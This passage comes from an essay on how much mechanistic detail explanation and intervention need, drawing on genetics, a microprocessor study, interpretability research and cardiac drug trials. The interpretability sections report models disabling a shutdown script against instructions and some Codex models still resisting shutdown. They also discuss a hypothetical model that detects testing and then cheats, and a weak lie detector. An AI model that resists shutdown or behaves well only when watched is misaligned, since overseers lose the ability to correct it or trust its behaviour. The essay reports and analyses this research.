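Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's argument about backups but reject his conclusion that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic. He considers no engineering remedy except backups, but they think many better remedies make a system simpler. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a safe one, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so that they have time to correct a mistake. People also don't have to foresee every accident, since a ship's lifeboats are useful whatever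 made it sink.

Perrow's argument therefore counts against trusting a part-by-part safety analysis much more than it counts against understanding the plant. He and his critics propose different remedies, but both depend on knowing how tightly the parts are connected. Designers can also loosen those connections, which people studying a cell or a national economy mostly can't do.

### When removing a part seems to change nothing

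Backups can also make it hard to find out what each part of a system does. Biologists often study a gene by "knocking it out", or disabling it, and seeing what goes wrong. In the late 1980s they discovered that switching on a gene called MyoD could turn skin-like cells into muscle cells, so it seemed an obvious candidate for the gene that makes muscle. Yet mice bred without it were healthy and had apparently normal muscle. These mice made more of the product of a related gene, Myf5. Mice without Myf5 also formed muscle, but mice lacking both genes had no skeletal muscle and died soon after birth.

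Suppose a and b are 1 when the two genes work and 0 when they do not. Whether muscle forms is then roughly

M = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

In a normal mouse, a, b and M are all 1. Disabling either gene alone leaves M at 1, but disabling both makes it 0. A researcher who tested the genes one at a time and added up the effects would wrongly conclude that disabling both would have no effect. A drug that blocked only one of the genes might fail because the other would keep M at 1, even if the drug's designers had described the blocked gene's action perfectly.

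The biologists eventually got the right answer by removing both genes. They knew which two to try because the genes closely resemble each other. Without such a clue, they would have faced about 200 million possible pairs, since a mouse has about 20,000 genes. When parts are redundant, removing one at a time doesn't reveal what they do, and people need some idea of the mechanism to know which parts to remove together.

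### A chip with nothing hidden

Removing a part can mislead researchers even when the part has no backup. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) turned Lazebnik's joke about the radio into an experiment. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's video game console. Other researchers had already photographed the silicon and mapped the connections of 3,510 transistors, so a computer could simulate the chip exactly and record every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulated chip (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), treated them as behaviours of an animal, and applied standard methods from neuroscience.

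First they damaged the chip's transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still reached its first picture. Damage to any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Damaging the rest, about 45 per cent of the total, made no difference. In a brain, results like these might suggest that researchers had found the cells for a particular behaviour. By the same reasoning, the chip seemed to have transistors for Donkey Kong.

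No transistor in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied is dedicated to a single game. Each one helps with a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and disabling it stops a game that needs that operation while starting up. A transistor can therefore be necessary for a game without being specific to it. Jonas and Kording expected that their findings would probably not carry over to other games.

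Their other methods did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the dot most recently drawn on the screen, but none of the five shown in the paper directly helped set it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like a brain's, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. For example, when the chip ran Pitfall, the test missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the chip's other small stores of data. Jonas and Kording also reduced all the activity to six underlying signals. This correctly recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but it did not show them how the chip processes information.

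The chip is far simpler than a brain and has much less redundancy, and Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from one to the other. They don't conclude that the chip is beyond understanding. Engineering students learn how its transistors form logic gates, the gates form adders, and the adders serve the whole processor. The neuroscience methods did not find that hierarchy, even with every detail of the chip available. Jonas and Kording thought researchers would do better if they could control exactly which instructions the chip was running, or if they had a theory that led them to look for adders. Their experiment is therefore evidence against gathering detail without an idea of how the system is organised. It tested whether the methods gave a satisfying understanding of the chip, and nobody tried to use the results to repair or improve it.

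### The argument against mechanistic interpretability

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott apply this view to AI. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. An explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so it has to be about a billion times smaller than the weights. If such compression were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have made the model itself far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a picture, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

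A short explanation also keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions. Suppose researchers find that a car's vision system recognises pedestrians by their upright shape and moving legs. That explanation may be accurate for nearly every picture but no help in predicting whether the system will recognise a child in a long raincoat crouching at the kerb. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the danger often lies in such edge cases.

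They recommend starting from higher-level properties, as they say meteorologists and psychologists do. Their preferred method is representation engineering, a form of steering in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons, such as one associated with honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. They note that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that organisation matters more than any one component. They have used representation engineering in their own research, so they are not neutral judges of it. The method also still requires access to the model's internals.

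Weather forecasts rest on physical mechanism even though forecasters don't follow individual molecules, so the comparison with meteorology supports the case against detail less than it seems to. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells several kilometres wide, use the laws of motion and heat to calculate how air, warmth and moisture pass between them, and approximate anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud. This is a mechanistic account with coarse variables. Forecasters can ignore the molecules because the molecules' motions average out, as in Weaver's unorganised complexity. Nobody has shown that the neurons of a language model average out in the same way. If Hayek was right about organised systems, a high-level summary of a language model might also lose the connections that matter.

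An explanation can be useful without covering everything or fitting in one person's head. No mechanic remembers every part of an airliner, but the maintenance manual is still useful. Researchers found out why a paper label on an apple could fool CLIP, and they could warn people about labels without explaining the rest of the model. This reply is weaker against the point about edge cases, because a safety inspector often needs to know that there are no other faults, and finding one fault does not show that.

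Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to the record of mechanistic interpretability. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, used for one kind of task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those components performed worse. Sparse autoencoders, a more recent hope, had also disappointed. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns over a decade "roughly nonexistent", which is hard to reconcile with the improved models that Potts lists. A poor record also doesn't show that a goal is out of reach. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley could not say what let ions through a nerve membrane, and biologists needed decades to find out. The record is more useful for deciding how to divide a research budget, and Hendrycks and Hiscott ask only for less spending on mechanistic interpretability.

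### Systems with no shortcut

Hayek expected that computers would make prediction easy once someone had all the facts. A researcher with a background in biology and social science doubted this in *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from November 2022. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years, but a computationally irreducible system allows no such shortcut. The only way to learn its future state is to let it run.

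Even simple systems can be irreducible. One example is a row of coloured squares with a rule that sets each square's next colour from its current colour and those of its neighbours. With some rules, even someone who knows the rule and the whole first row can find the thousandth row only by working out every row in between, and changing one square at the start can transform everything that follows. The essayist expected advanced AI systems acting in the world to be irreducible too, in which case the most efficient way to predict what one will do would be to run it in exactly the environment where people plan to use it. Coarse models, such as those of game theory, might still make reliable predictions in new conditions, but only about a few general features.

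The essayist cited the Human Brain Project as a warning. The $1.6 billion programme set out to simulate the brain from its neurons up and fell far short. A reader who had worked in neuroscience replied that poor management and inflated goals might explain the failure just as well.

Other readers of *The limited upside of interpretability* questioned how much irreducibility rules out. One, Erik, gave the example of AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than people. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Fine detail can therefore support a coarse prediction, and people's most pressing questions about an AI system, such as whether it is deceiving them, are coarse. Another reader, Beth, objected that the argument "proves much too much", because people are also very complex and we predict each other fairly well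 from goals and habits. A third pointed out that predictability comes in degrees. Models in chemistry often hold up well in new conditions while models in ecology often don't, and it is hard to know in advance which field the study of networks will resemble.

The essayist conceded that interpretability would produce useful knowledge, but said it would probably do so too slowly to make advanced AI safe in time.

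Running the system to see what it does also runs into the problem Amodei raised, because a deceptive model can behave well while people test it. Erik imagined researchers finding a computation inside a model that checks whether the model is being tested. When they change the result of that computation, the model starts trying to cheat people. Erik thought this scenario was unrealistically optimistic, but irreducibility does not rule it out. The researchers would not be able to predict the model's individual actions, but they would still know enough not to release it.

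## The case for only as much detail as the intervention needs

Someone who discovers that an AI model behaves well only when it is being tested needs to know little else about it to decide not to release it. Supporters of the third position think most decisions are like this. A person choosing an action needs to know how the variables it involves are related, and learning more takes effort without changing the choice. Few people would disagree with that in general, but it is hard to tell in advance which details are safe to leave out.

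### Are more details better?

Philosophers first argued about this as a question about explanation. Several critics read the mechanists as holding that every added detail about a mechanism improves an explanation of what it does. Some passages can be read that way. Bradley (2018), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, cites Lindley Darden's warning that filler terms can hide the gaps in a sketch of a mechanism, and the social theorist Jon Elster's view that to explain something is to open the black box and show "the nuts and bolts". If mechanists did believe that every added detail improves an explanation, they would be wrong about how science works, because scientists routinely leave out most of what they know.

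Craver denies being committed to the view that more detail always makes an explanation better, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) says that a model of how a system works must reveal something about the system's parts, but need not describe all of them and does not get better merely by describing more.

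Craver and David Kaplan gave a fuller reply in 2020. They argued that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast between what happened and a stated alternative. For example, an electric kettle switches off at 100 degrees rather than 80 because steam reaches a metal strip, which bends and breaks the circuit. If the kettle takes four minutes rather than two, that is because of the power of the heating element and the amount of water. The strip is relevant to the first explanation but not the second, and the colour of the plastic is relevant to neither.

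Kohár and Krickel (2020), in *Compare and Contrast*, think this reply needs repairs. They say it is unclear how a mechanist should work out which details are relevant to a contrast. They also raise a "vertical" version of the original complaint. Even if only relevant parts count, each of them has parts of its own. The strip bends because its two metals expand at different rates, and they do so because of how their atoms bond, so the demand for detail seems to continue at lower levels. Kohár and Krickel believe that mechanists can answer both challenges. Someone who wants to act can stop sooner anyway, since a person repairing a kettle can fit a new strip but can't alter how metal atoms bond.

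People can also stop at a higher level if they only want to change something and don't ask why the change works. Siegel and Craver imagine a girl, Anna, who pops a balloon by heating it with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing how its molecules move. At constant pressure, air takes up about a fifth more room at 80 °C than at 20 °C. The law therefore explains why the balloon popped, and Anna can use it to keep the next one from popping. It does not explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in numbers. Anna would need to know how molecules behave to explain the expansion and to see when the law will fail, as it does in a gas so cold and dense that the attraction between molecules matters.

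Bradley gives a reason why leaving out detail sometimes helps. An explanation has two parts, a statement of what happened and a rule that links it to the result. Suppose Bob coughs at a concert and annoys the conductor. "Bob coughed" is more informative than "someone coughed", but adding Bob's name to the rule makes it less informative, because "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed" covers fewer cases than "if anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed". An usher who knows only the rule about Bob will remove him but won't expect someone else's cough to annoy the conductor.

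But a wider rule is only useful if it is true. Bradley points out that "all substances in the cyano group cause death" is a stronger claim than "cyanide causes death". The stronger claim is false, since the common antidepressant citalopram contains a cyano group. People who drop a detail from a rule assume that the detail makes no difference, and they may be wrong.

### Systems that differ in nearly every detail

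Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, go further than Craver and Kaplan. They argue that some models explain a system's behaviour for reasons other than the features they share with it. In one of their examples, imaginary particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to a few simple rules. No real liquid is like that, yet on a large scale the particles flow through a pipe much as water does, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Batterman and Rice say the model explains the flow because a separate argument shows that a whole class of systems flows this way and that the details distinguishing them are irrelevant.

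Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, doubts that the grid can explain the water merely because both belong to the same class. Both belong to it equally, so membership can't account for why the grid is supposed to explain the water and not the reverse. And if someone asks why they belong to the same class, the natural answer is that they share some features, such as conserving momentum when particles collide. Those features, rather than class membership, then seem to provide the explanation.

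An engineer can predict how liquid flows through a pipe without modeling its molecules. In slow, smooth flow, doubling the width of a pipe lets through sixteen times as much liquid at the same pressure, whether the liquid is water or oil. The molecules matter only through the liquid's density and its viscosity, or resistance to flowing. An engineer who replaces water with syrup only has to measure those two numbers again.

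### One total, two diets

Sometimes no single number is detailed enough to guide an intervention. Doctors once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes how researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered the total and got conflicting results, with higher cholesterol linked to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. The usual explanation is that the total combines LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, with HDL cholesterol, which was thought to prevent it.

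The effect of raising total cholesterol can't be determined without specifying how much of the increase is LDL and how much is HDL. Suppose, using invented figures, that each unit of LDL adds 0.02 to a risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts 0.03. A diet that raises total cholesterol by 10 units then raises the score by 0.2 if the increase is all LDL, but lowers it by 0.3 if the increase is all HDL.

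Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a change to total cholesterol ambiguous because its effect depends on the levels of LDL and HDL that make up the total. In their hypothetical example, a person with high LDL and low HDL has an 80% chance of heart disease, while a person with low LDL and high HDL has a 10% chance, though both have the same "medium" total. The rate in the whole population works out to about 48%, so bringing everyone to a medium total could lower the rate to as low as 10% or raise it to as high as 80%.

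A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the trial drug produced medium total cholesterol by raising HDL, the researchers would report a 10% rate of heart disease, and their data would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could produce a rate of 80%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the way the trial changed the variable.

Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that only the total matters for heart disease. A medium total now gives a 30% chance of heart disease however a person arrives at it, so a doctor concerned only with heart disease can safely act on the total alone. But HDL also causes a second illness in the example, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. For that illness, a medium total is as ambiguous as before. A coarse variable can be adequate for one outcome and misleading for another,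 so a doctor who checks only the intended effect may miss a side effect.

The example simplifies the medicine. Drug trials have mostly failed to show that raising HDL protects the heart, so even the more detailed description may be wrong about the cause.

### Intervene first or simplify first

The cholesterol case suggests a general test. A coarse model simplified from a detailed one is safe to act on if making a change in it always gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the detailed model and then simplifying the result. With a gas, for example, someone could calculate how heating speeds up every molecule and then work out the new temperature and pressure, or could go straight to the gas law. The answers agree, so nobody needs to track the molecules.

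Rubenstein and colleagues made this precise. Let X be the state of the detailed model and Y the state of the coarse one. Let τ be the function that simplifies a detailed state, and ω the function that matches each detailed intervention i with a coarse one. The coarse model passes if

P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i))) for every allowed intervention i

Every coarse intervention must also match at least one detailed intervention, so that people could carry it out. Total cholesterol is too coarse to predict the change in risk. "Raise LDL by 10" and "raise HDL by 10" both match the coarse intervention "raise the total by 10", but the first changes risk by +0.2 and the second by −0.3. A model that uses only total cholesterol must give the same answer for both.

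How much detail a model needs depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe an election with 99 voters, in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. Members of a group are equally likely to respond to the advertisements, so a coarse model can replace the 99 votes with three group totals and still give the right answer about every choice of advertisements. But if somebody can bribe voter number 3, the coarse model cannot represent the bribe. Similarly, if every diet on the market raised LDL and HDL in equal parts, 10 more units of cholesterol would always lower the risk score by 0.05, and doctors could rely on the total until a company sold a diet that raised the two in unequal parts.

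Beckers and Halpern think Rubenstein and colleagues' definition is still too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities or a convenient way of matching interventions can hide a real difference between two models. Their stricter versions require the matching to follow from τ and the models to agree in every set of background conditions, not just on average. They expect the most useful version to be one in which each detailed variable contributes to only one coarse variable.

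Researchers need a detailed model before they can apply the test in full. Someone who had never heard of HDL could not have run it on total cholesterol. Following the advice to use only as much detail as necessary may therefore require more detail than it saves. A cruder check needs no detailed model. Researchers can change the coarse variable in several ways and see whether the outcome changes by the same amount each time. The conflicting diet experiments were in effect such a check, and total cholesterol failed it.

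### Can a coarse description be better than a detailed one?

A coarse model that passes the test is as good as the detailed one for the interventions it covers. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues argued in 2013 that it can be better, because causes at the coarse level can determine their effects more reliably. They called this causal emergence and measured it with a quantity called effective information. To calculate it, set a system to each of its n states equally often and see how much its next state reveals about the state you chose:

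EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / p̄ⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that state i leads to state j, and p̄ⱼ is the average of those probabilities over all starting states.

A cat lives in a house with three rooms downstairs and an attic. If it is in any downstairs room, an hour later it is equally likely to be in any of the three. If someone puts it in the attic, it stays there. Each downstairs room contributes log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, because finding the cat downstairs later reveals only that it did not start in the attic. The attic contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average, called effective information, is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits. If we merge the three rooms into a single "downstairs" state, each of the two remaining states leads to itself with certainty, and effective information rises to 1 bit, although the description has less detail.

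In 2022, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee criticised the theory, objecting among other things that the theorist, not the system, supplies the rule that every state be chosen equally often. Under this rule, the cat is put in the attic a quarter of the time in the detailed description but half the time in the coarse one. If the experimenter instead uses the attic half the time in both cases, and each downstairs room a sixth of the time, the detailed description gives exactly 1 bit, just as the coarse one does, so the apparent gain came from changing the experiment.

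They also showed that Hoel's coarse variables can make interventions ambiguous, as total cholesterol does. Suppose the attic stairs start in the kitchen, so that a cat in the kitchen has a 10% chance of being in the attic an hour later. The coarse description still scores higher than the detailed one, at about 0.89 bits against 0.73. But putting the cat downstairs now carries a 10% risk if it goes in the kitchen and no risk if it goes in another room. The coarse description averages these into a risk of about 3%, which is wrong for every downstairs room.

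Hoel's revised 2025 version of the theory divides the causal contribution among all of a system's scales instead of looking for one best scale. This is a more modest claim about coarse descriptions, and someone who wants to intervene still has to know some of the details they leave out.

### Testing an explanation of a neural network

Interpretability researchers use the two-route test, which they call causal abstraction. The detailed model is a neural network, and the coarse one is a simple algorithm that the network may have learned. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, traces the practical version, called an interchange intervention, to work by Rubenstein's and Beckers's groups.

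Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think it adds the first two, then adds the third to the result. They run it on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 5 + 1 + 7. Then they run the first sum again, but replace the activity that supposedly holds 2 + 3 with the corresponding activity from the second run, which should hold 5 + 1. If they are right, the network will output 10 instead of 9. They score their hypothesis by the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

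The score depends on how freely researchers may translate between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated translation can match any network to any algorithm. They then did this with language models whose weights were still random, using the task of completing sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the milk to". The untrained models had learned nothing about names, but the swaps worked 100% of the time because the translation supplied the algorithm. So an intervention can have the predicted effect even when the explanation behind it is false.

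Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear translations, which are too simple to perform the network's computation themselves. But evidence is growing that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear translation will miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set a limit on how complicated a translation may be.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish good explanations from deliberately wrong ones. It used ten simulated systems for which people already agree on the right high-level explanation. Measures of how well an explanation fits the data were unreliable, because different mechanisms can produce the same data. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated good explanations from bad ones, and only when researchers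 also intervened on the variables that the explanation leaves out.

That last step would have exposed the mistake of the gardener who understood tomato roots but had never thought about weeds. Changing the weeds would have changed the tomatoes, which could not happen if the gardener's account were correct.

Méloux and colleagues propose a new measure that includes this step. It passed every test and sometimes needed as few as 30 interventions. It also measures how far an explanation falls short, whereas strict causal abstraction only passes or fails it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this all-or-nothing standard makes partial explanations hard to assess. But Méloux and colleagues chose systems whose explanations they knew and built the translations by hand, while researchers who study a large language model start with neither a known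 explanation nor a translation.

### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team adopted a practical form of this position in December 2025, when it gave up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks, partly because of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The team now recommends that researchers start from a problem that matters for safety and choose a proxy task, which stands in for the real problem and can be measured on today's models. It advises them to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and to use more elaborate methods only when these fail.

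The DeepMind team gives an example from its own work. Researchers had AI models solve math problems on a computer and told them that they would be shut down before they had finished. The models could disable the computer's shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The DeepMind team read the written reasoning of one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team stated in the prompt that shutting down took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. This answered the team's question, so it stopped there without examining the model's neurons.

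The fix shows that the conflict between instructions mattered in Gemini, and that a coarse account was enough to change the model's behaviour. The same account may not hold for other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resist shutdown with the clearer prompt, and the DeepMind team could only guess at the reason because it had no access to those models' internals.

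Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that flags a lie only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a test and still miss every careful lie. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how their task might differ from the real problem. It also suggests that people exploring out of curiosity stop after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and check whether they have found anything that helps with a real task.

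Some researchers think this attitude discourages the most important work. One objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team concedes that the objection might be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. They do not want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, and they find it hard to tell whether too many people are doing it. But they expect curiosity-driven basic science to attract more researchers than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing work.

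A critic writing in 2026 described pragmatic interpretability as a trap. Such research can aim to learn how a model works or to improve a score on a task, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Methods that use a model's internals take extra effort, but researchers have to compare them with prompting and other methods that don't use them. The critic expects projects to survive based on their scores, so researchers will gradually stop asking whether they have learned anything about the model. The critic would prefer researchers to commit to one aim.

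The critic's main example is a technique in which one language model describes another's internal activity in ordinary words. Its developers acknowledge that they cannot trace a given description to a specific part of the activity, and that the description may include things that aren't there. These limits are a good reason not to mistake a useful tool for an explanation. The example is weaker evidence that such work crowds out better research, because the critic does not identify any that people abandoned to build the tool.

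The history of the nerve impulse partly supports the critic's worry. For decades, researchers who argued about ion channels had little to offer a dentist who already used procaine, and their work might have ended if it had been judged on pain relief. But the DeepMind team also counts correctly predicting an intervention's effect as success on a proxy task, provided the subject matters for safety. Under an equivalent rule in biology, the channel researchers could have justified their work by correctly predicting the effect of cutting the sodium channel's protein chain, even if they hadn't produced a better anaesthetic.

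## The case for trials over mechanistic reasoning, and medicine's record

Biologists could test a prediction about the sodium channel at a laboratory bench, but testing a prediction that a drug will lengthen lives may take years and hundreds of patients. Doctors have often acted on such predictions without testing them. Supporters of evidence-based medicine, a movement that took shape in the early 1990s, want doctors to rely on a controlled comparison wherever they can get one. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson 2019) describes how the movement's supporters rank evidence, with clinical studies at the top and reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom or left out. One American training course ranks animal and laboratory research below opinions.

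Part of the case for trials is medicine's record. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, lists useless or harmful practices that rested on mistaken beliefs about mechanisms, such as putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, gives two reasons to expect more such errors. A treatment may set off unforeseen processes that cancel its benefit, and a gripping story about how it works can discourage people from checking.

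### Why a trial works without an explanation

In 1987 Petitti, Perlman and Sidney compared 2,656 women who took hormone replacement therapy with 3,437 who did not. Those on hormones had lower death rates from all causes except cancer. A protective effect was plausible, since oestrogen seemed to lower blood fats, widen blood vessels and make clots less likely. Howick recounts that researchers also noticed that women who took no hormones were more likely to be murdered. Hormones do not prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in some other way, perhaps in wealth or neighbourhood. A randomised trial in 2002 then pointed to harm rather than protection, at least for women over 60.

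Researchers can match two groups for age or smoking, but only if they know that age and smoking matter. Random assignment also tends to balance factors that nobody has thought of, because a coin toss is unrelated to anything about the patient. Suppose 40 per cent of the patients in a trial smoke. With 20 patients in each group, the shares of smokers will typically differ by about 15 percentage points. With 1,000 in each, they will differ by about 2. An unknown gene that 40 per cent of patients carry would spread out just as evenly. If the treated group then does clearly better, the treatment is the most likely reason, whether or not anyone knows how it works. Wilde quotes Richard Ashcroft's remark that "our theories at this more basic level could simply be wrong."

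The philosopher John Worrall objects that patients differ in so many ways that some differences probably won't balance out between a trial's groups, even though any one of them probably will, just as each lottery ticket will probably lose although one will win. This is a good reason to distrust a single small trial. It is less worrying in a large one, because the result depends on the combined effect of all the differences, and the usual margin of error allows for how far chance could shift that total.

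### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The standard example of mechanistic reasoning gone wrong involves heart attack survivors. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8 to 15 per cent of them died within a year. Half of these deaths were sudden, presumably because the heart lost its rhythm.

Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats, which begin out of turn in the heart's lower chambers, were more likely to die suddenly. They also knew that encainide and flecainide, which block sodium channels in heart muscle, suppress these beats, so they concluded that the drugs should save lives. Earlier trials of similar drugs had shown no clear benefit, but most were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a review of the interim results, notes that drug company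 records on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the harm to come.

The full trial began in June 1987. It accepted people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those in whom a drug suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 people had met this condition. The trial assigned them at random to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they were taking. The comparison therefore included only people whose heartbeat had responded to a drug as doctors expected.

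The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 33 (4.5 per cent) had died of an abnormal heart rhythm or survived a cardiac arrest, against 9 of 725 (1.2 per cent) on placebo. Deaths from all causes numbered 56 (7.7 per cent) on the drugs and 22 (3.0 per cent) on placebo, or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. They continued testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that early too because too many patients were dying.

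Extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. Doctors wrongly inferred that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. In Pearl's notation, they knew that P(death | many extra beats) was high, but they needed to know P(death | do(drug)). The extra beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, as a low barometer reading is a sign of a storm. The drugs also had another effect on the heart that the count of extra beats did not measure.

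Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, think the drugs did harm by slowing electrical impulses in muscle that was short of blood. Normally an impulse crosses the heart and dies out, because the muscle behind it needs a moment to recover. In a damaged heart it may travel round a loop of tissue. If the muscle has recovered by the time the impulse returns, the impulse goes round again, and the heart may beat too fast to pump properly. This can happen when

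L > v × r

where L is the length of the loop, v the speed of the impulse and r the recovery time. Suppose the impulse travels at 50 centimetres a second and the muscle recovers in a quarter of a second. Then v × r is 12.5 centimetres, and the impulse cannot keep circling a 10-centimetre loop. If a drug slows it to 30 centimetres a second, v × r falls to 7.5 and it can. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the deaths, and the investigators themselves could not say what had caused them.

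A supporter of the mechanism-first view could reply that doctors had relied on a correlation between extra beats and death, and that a better account of the mechanism would have warned them. That is partly right, but the formula also suggests lengthening the recovery time until v × r exceeds the length of any loop. The drug d-sotalol lengthens it, and researchers tested the drug on similar patients in the SWORD trial. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, report that 5.0 per cent of patients on d-sotalol died, against 3.1 per cent on placebo, and this trial also stopped early. Slow recovery can itself set off dangerous rhythms, and doctors in the trial let it become slower than they would today. The more detailed account was therefore also incomplete, and researchers again needed a placebo group to discover that the drug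 was killing people.

### From the trial to the next patient

The preliminary report warned that nobody knew whether its results applied to other patients, but doctors came to avoid flecainide in almost anyone with an abnormal heart. Karakasis and colleagues point out that nearly four-fifths of the people in the trial had had a heart attack within the previous 30 days, and only about a fifth had hearts that pumped normally. In a later study of patients with stable coronary disease and a different rhythm disorder, 9.1 per cent of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3 per cent of matched patients on other drugs. But doctors may have given flecainide to the healthier patients. Another study found worse outcomes with drugs of this type in patients with badly obstructed arteries. Karakasis and colleagues are asking for new trials rather than a change in practice.

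Applying a good trial's result to patients unlike those in the trial can also kill. Benoxaprofen, a drug for muscle and joint pain, worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but killed some elderly patients when doctors prescribed it more widely. Mark Petticrew and Iain Chalmers have argued that doctors should presume that consistent results from good and varied trials apply elsewhere, unless they have reason to think otherwise. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright replied that a presumption is not evidence, and that a doctor who relies on one is betting.

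Cartwright's best-known example is a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, which Howick and colleagues describe in detail. It gave extra food to young children and to pregnant and nursing women, taught mothers about nutrition and weighed the children every month. Severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months, and a second round of the programme did similarly well. Bangladesh then adopted a similar project, but independent reviewers found little reason to believe it had any effect.

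Biology was probably not the reason, since children in both places grow when they eat more. But in Bangladesh, families often gave the extra food to other members or used it to replace meals the mother and child would have had anyway. The project taught mothers, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and in many homes the mother-in-law decided what people ate. Someone who knew that the programme in Tamil Nadu worked through mothers who controlled their children's food would have known to ask who controlled it in Bangladesh.

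Howick and colleagues accept this explanation but doubt that knowing it would have rescued the project. If advisers had noticed the problem and delivered food directly to the mothers, husbands and mothers-in-law might have resented this and taken it out on the women. That scenario is imaginary, and a small local trial could have tested the new plan. But such a trial would provide further black-box evidence, so in this case knowledge of the mechanism is most useful for deciding what to try.

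### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Some philosophers think doctors need evidence about mechanisms even before they apply a result elsewhere. According to the Russo-Williamson thesis, which Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007, establishing that a treatment causes an outcome normally requires establishing both that the two are correlated after accounting for other likely causes and that some mechanism linking them can explain the correlation.

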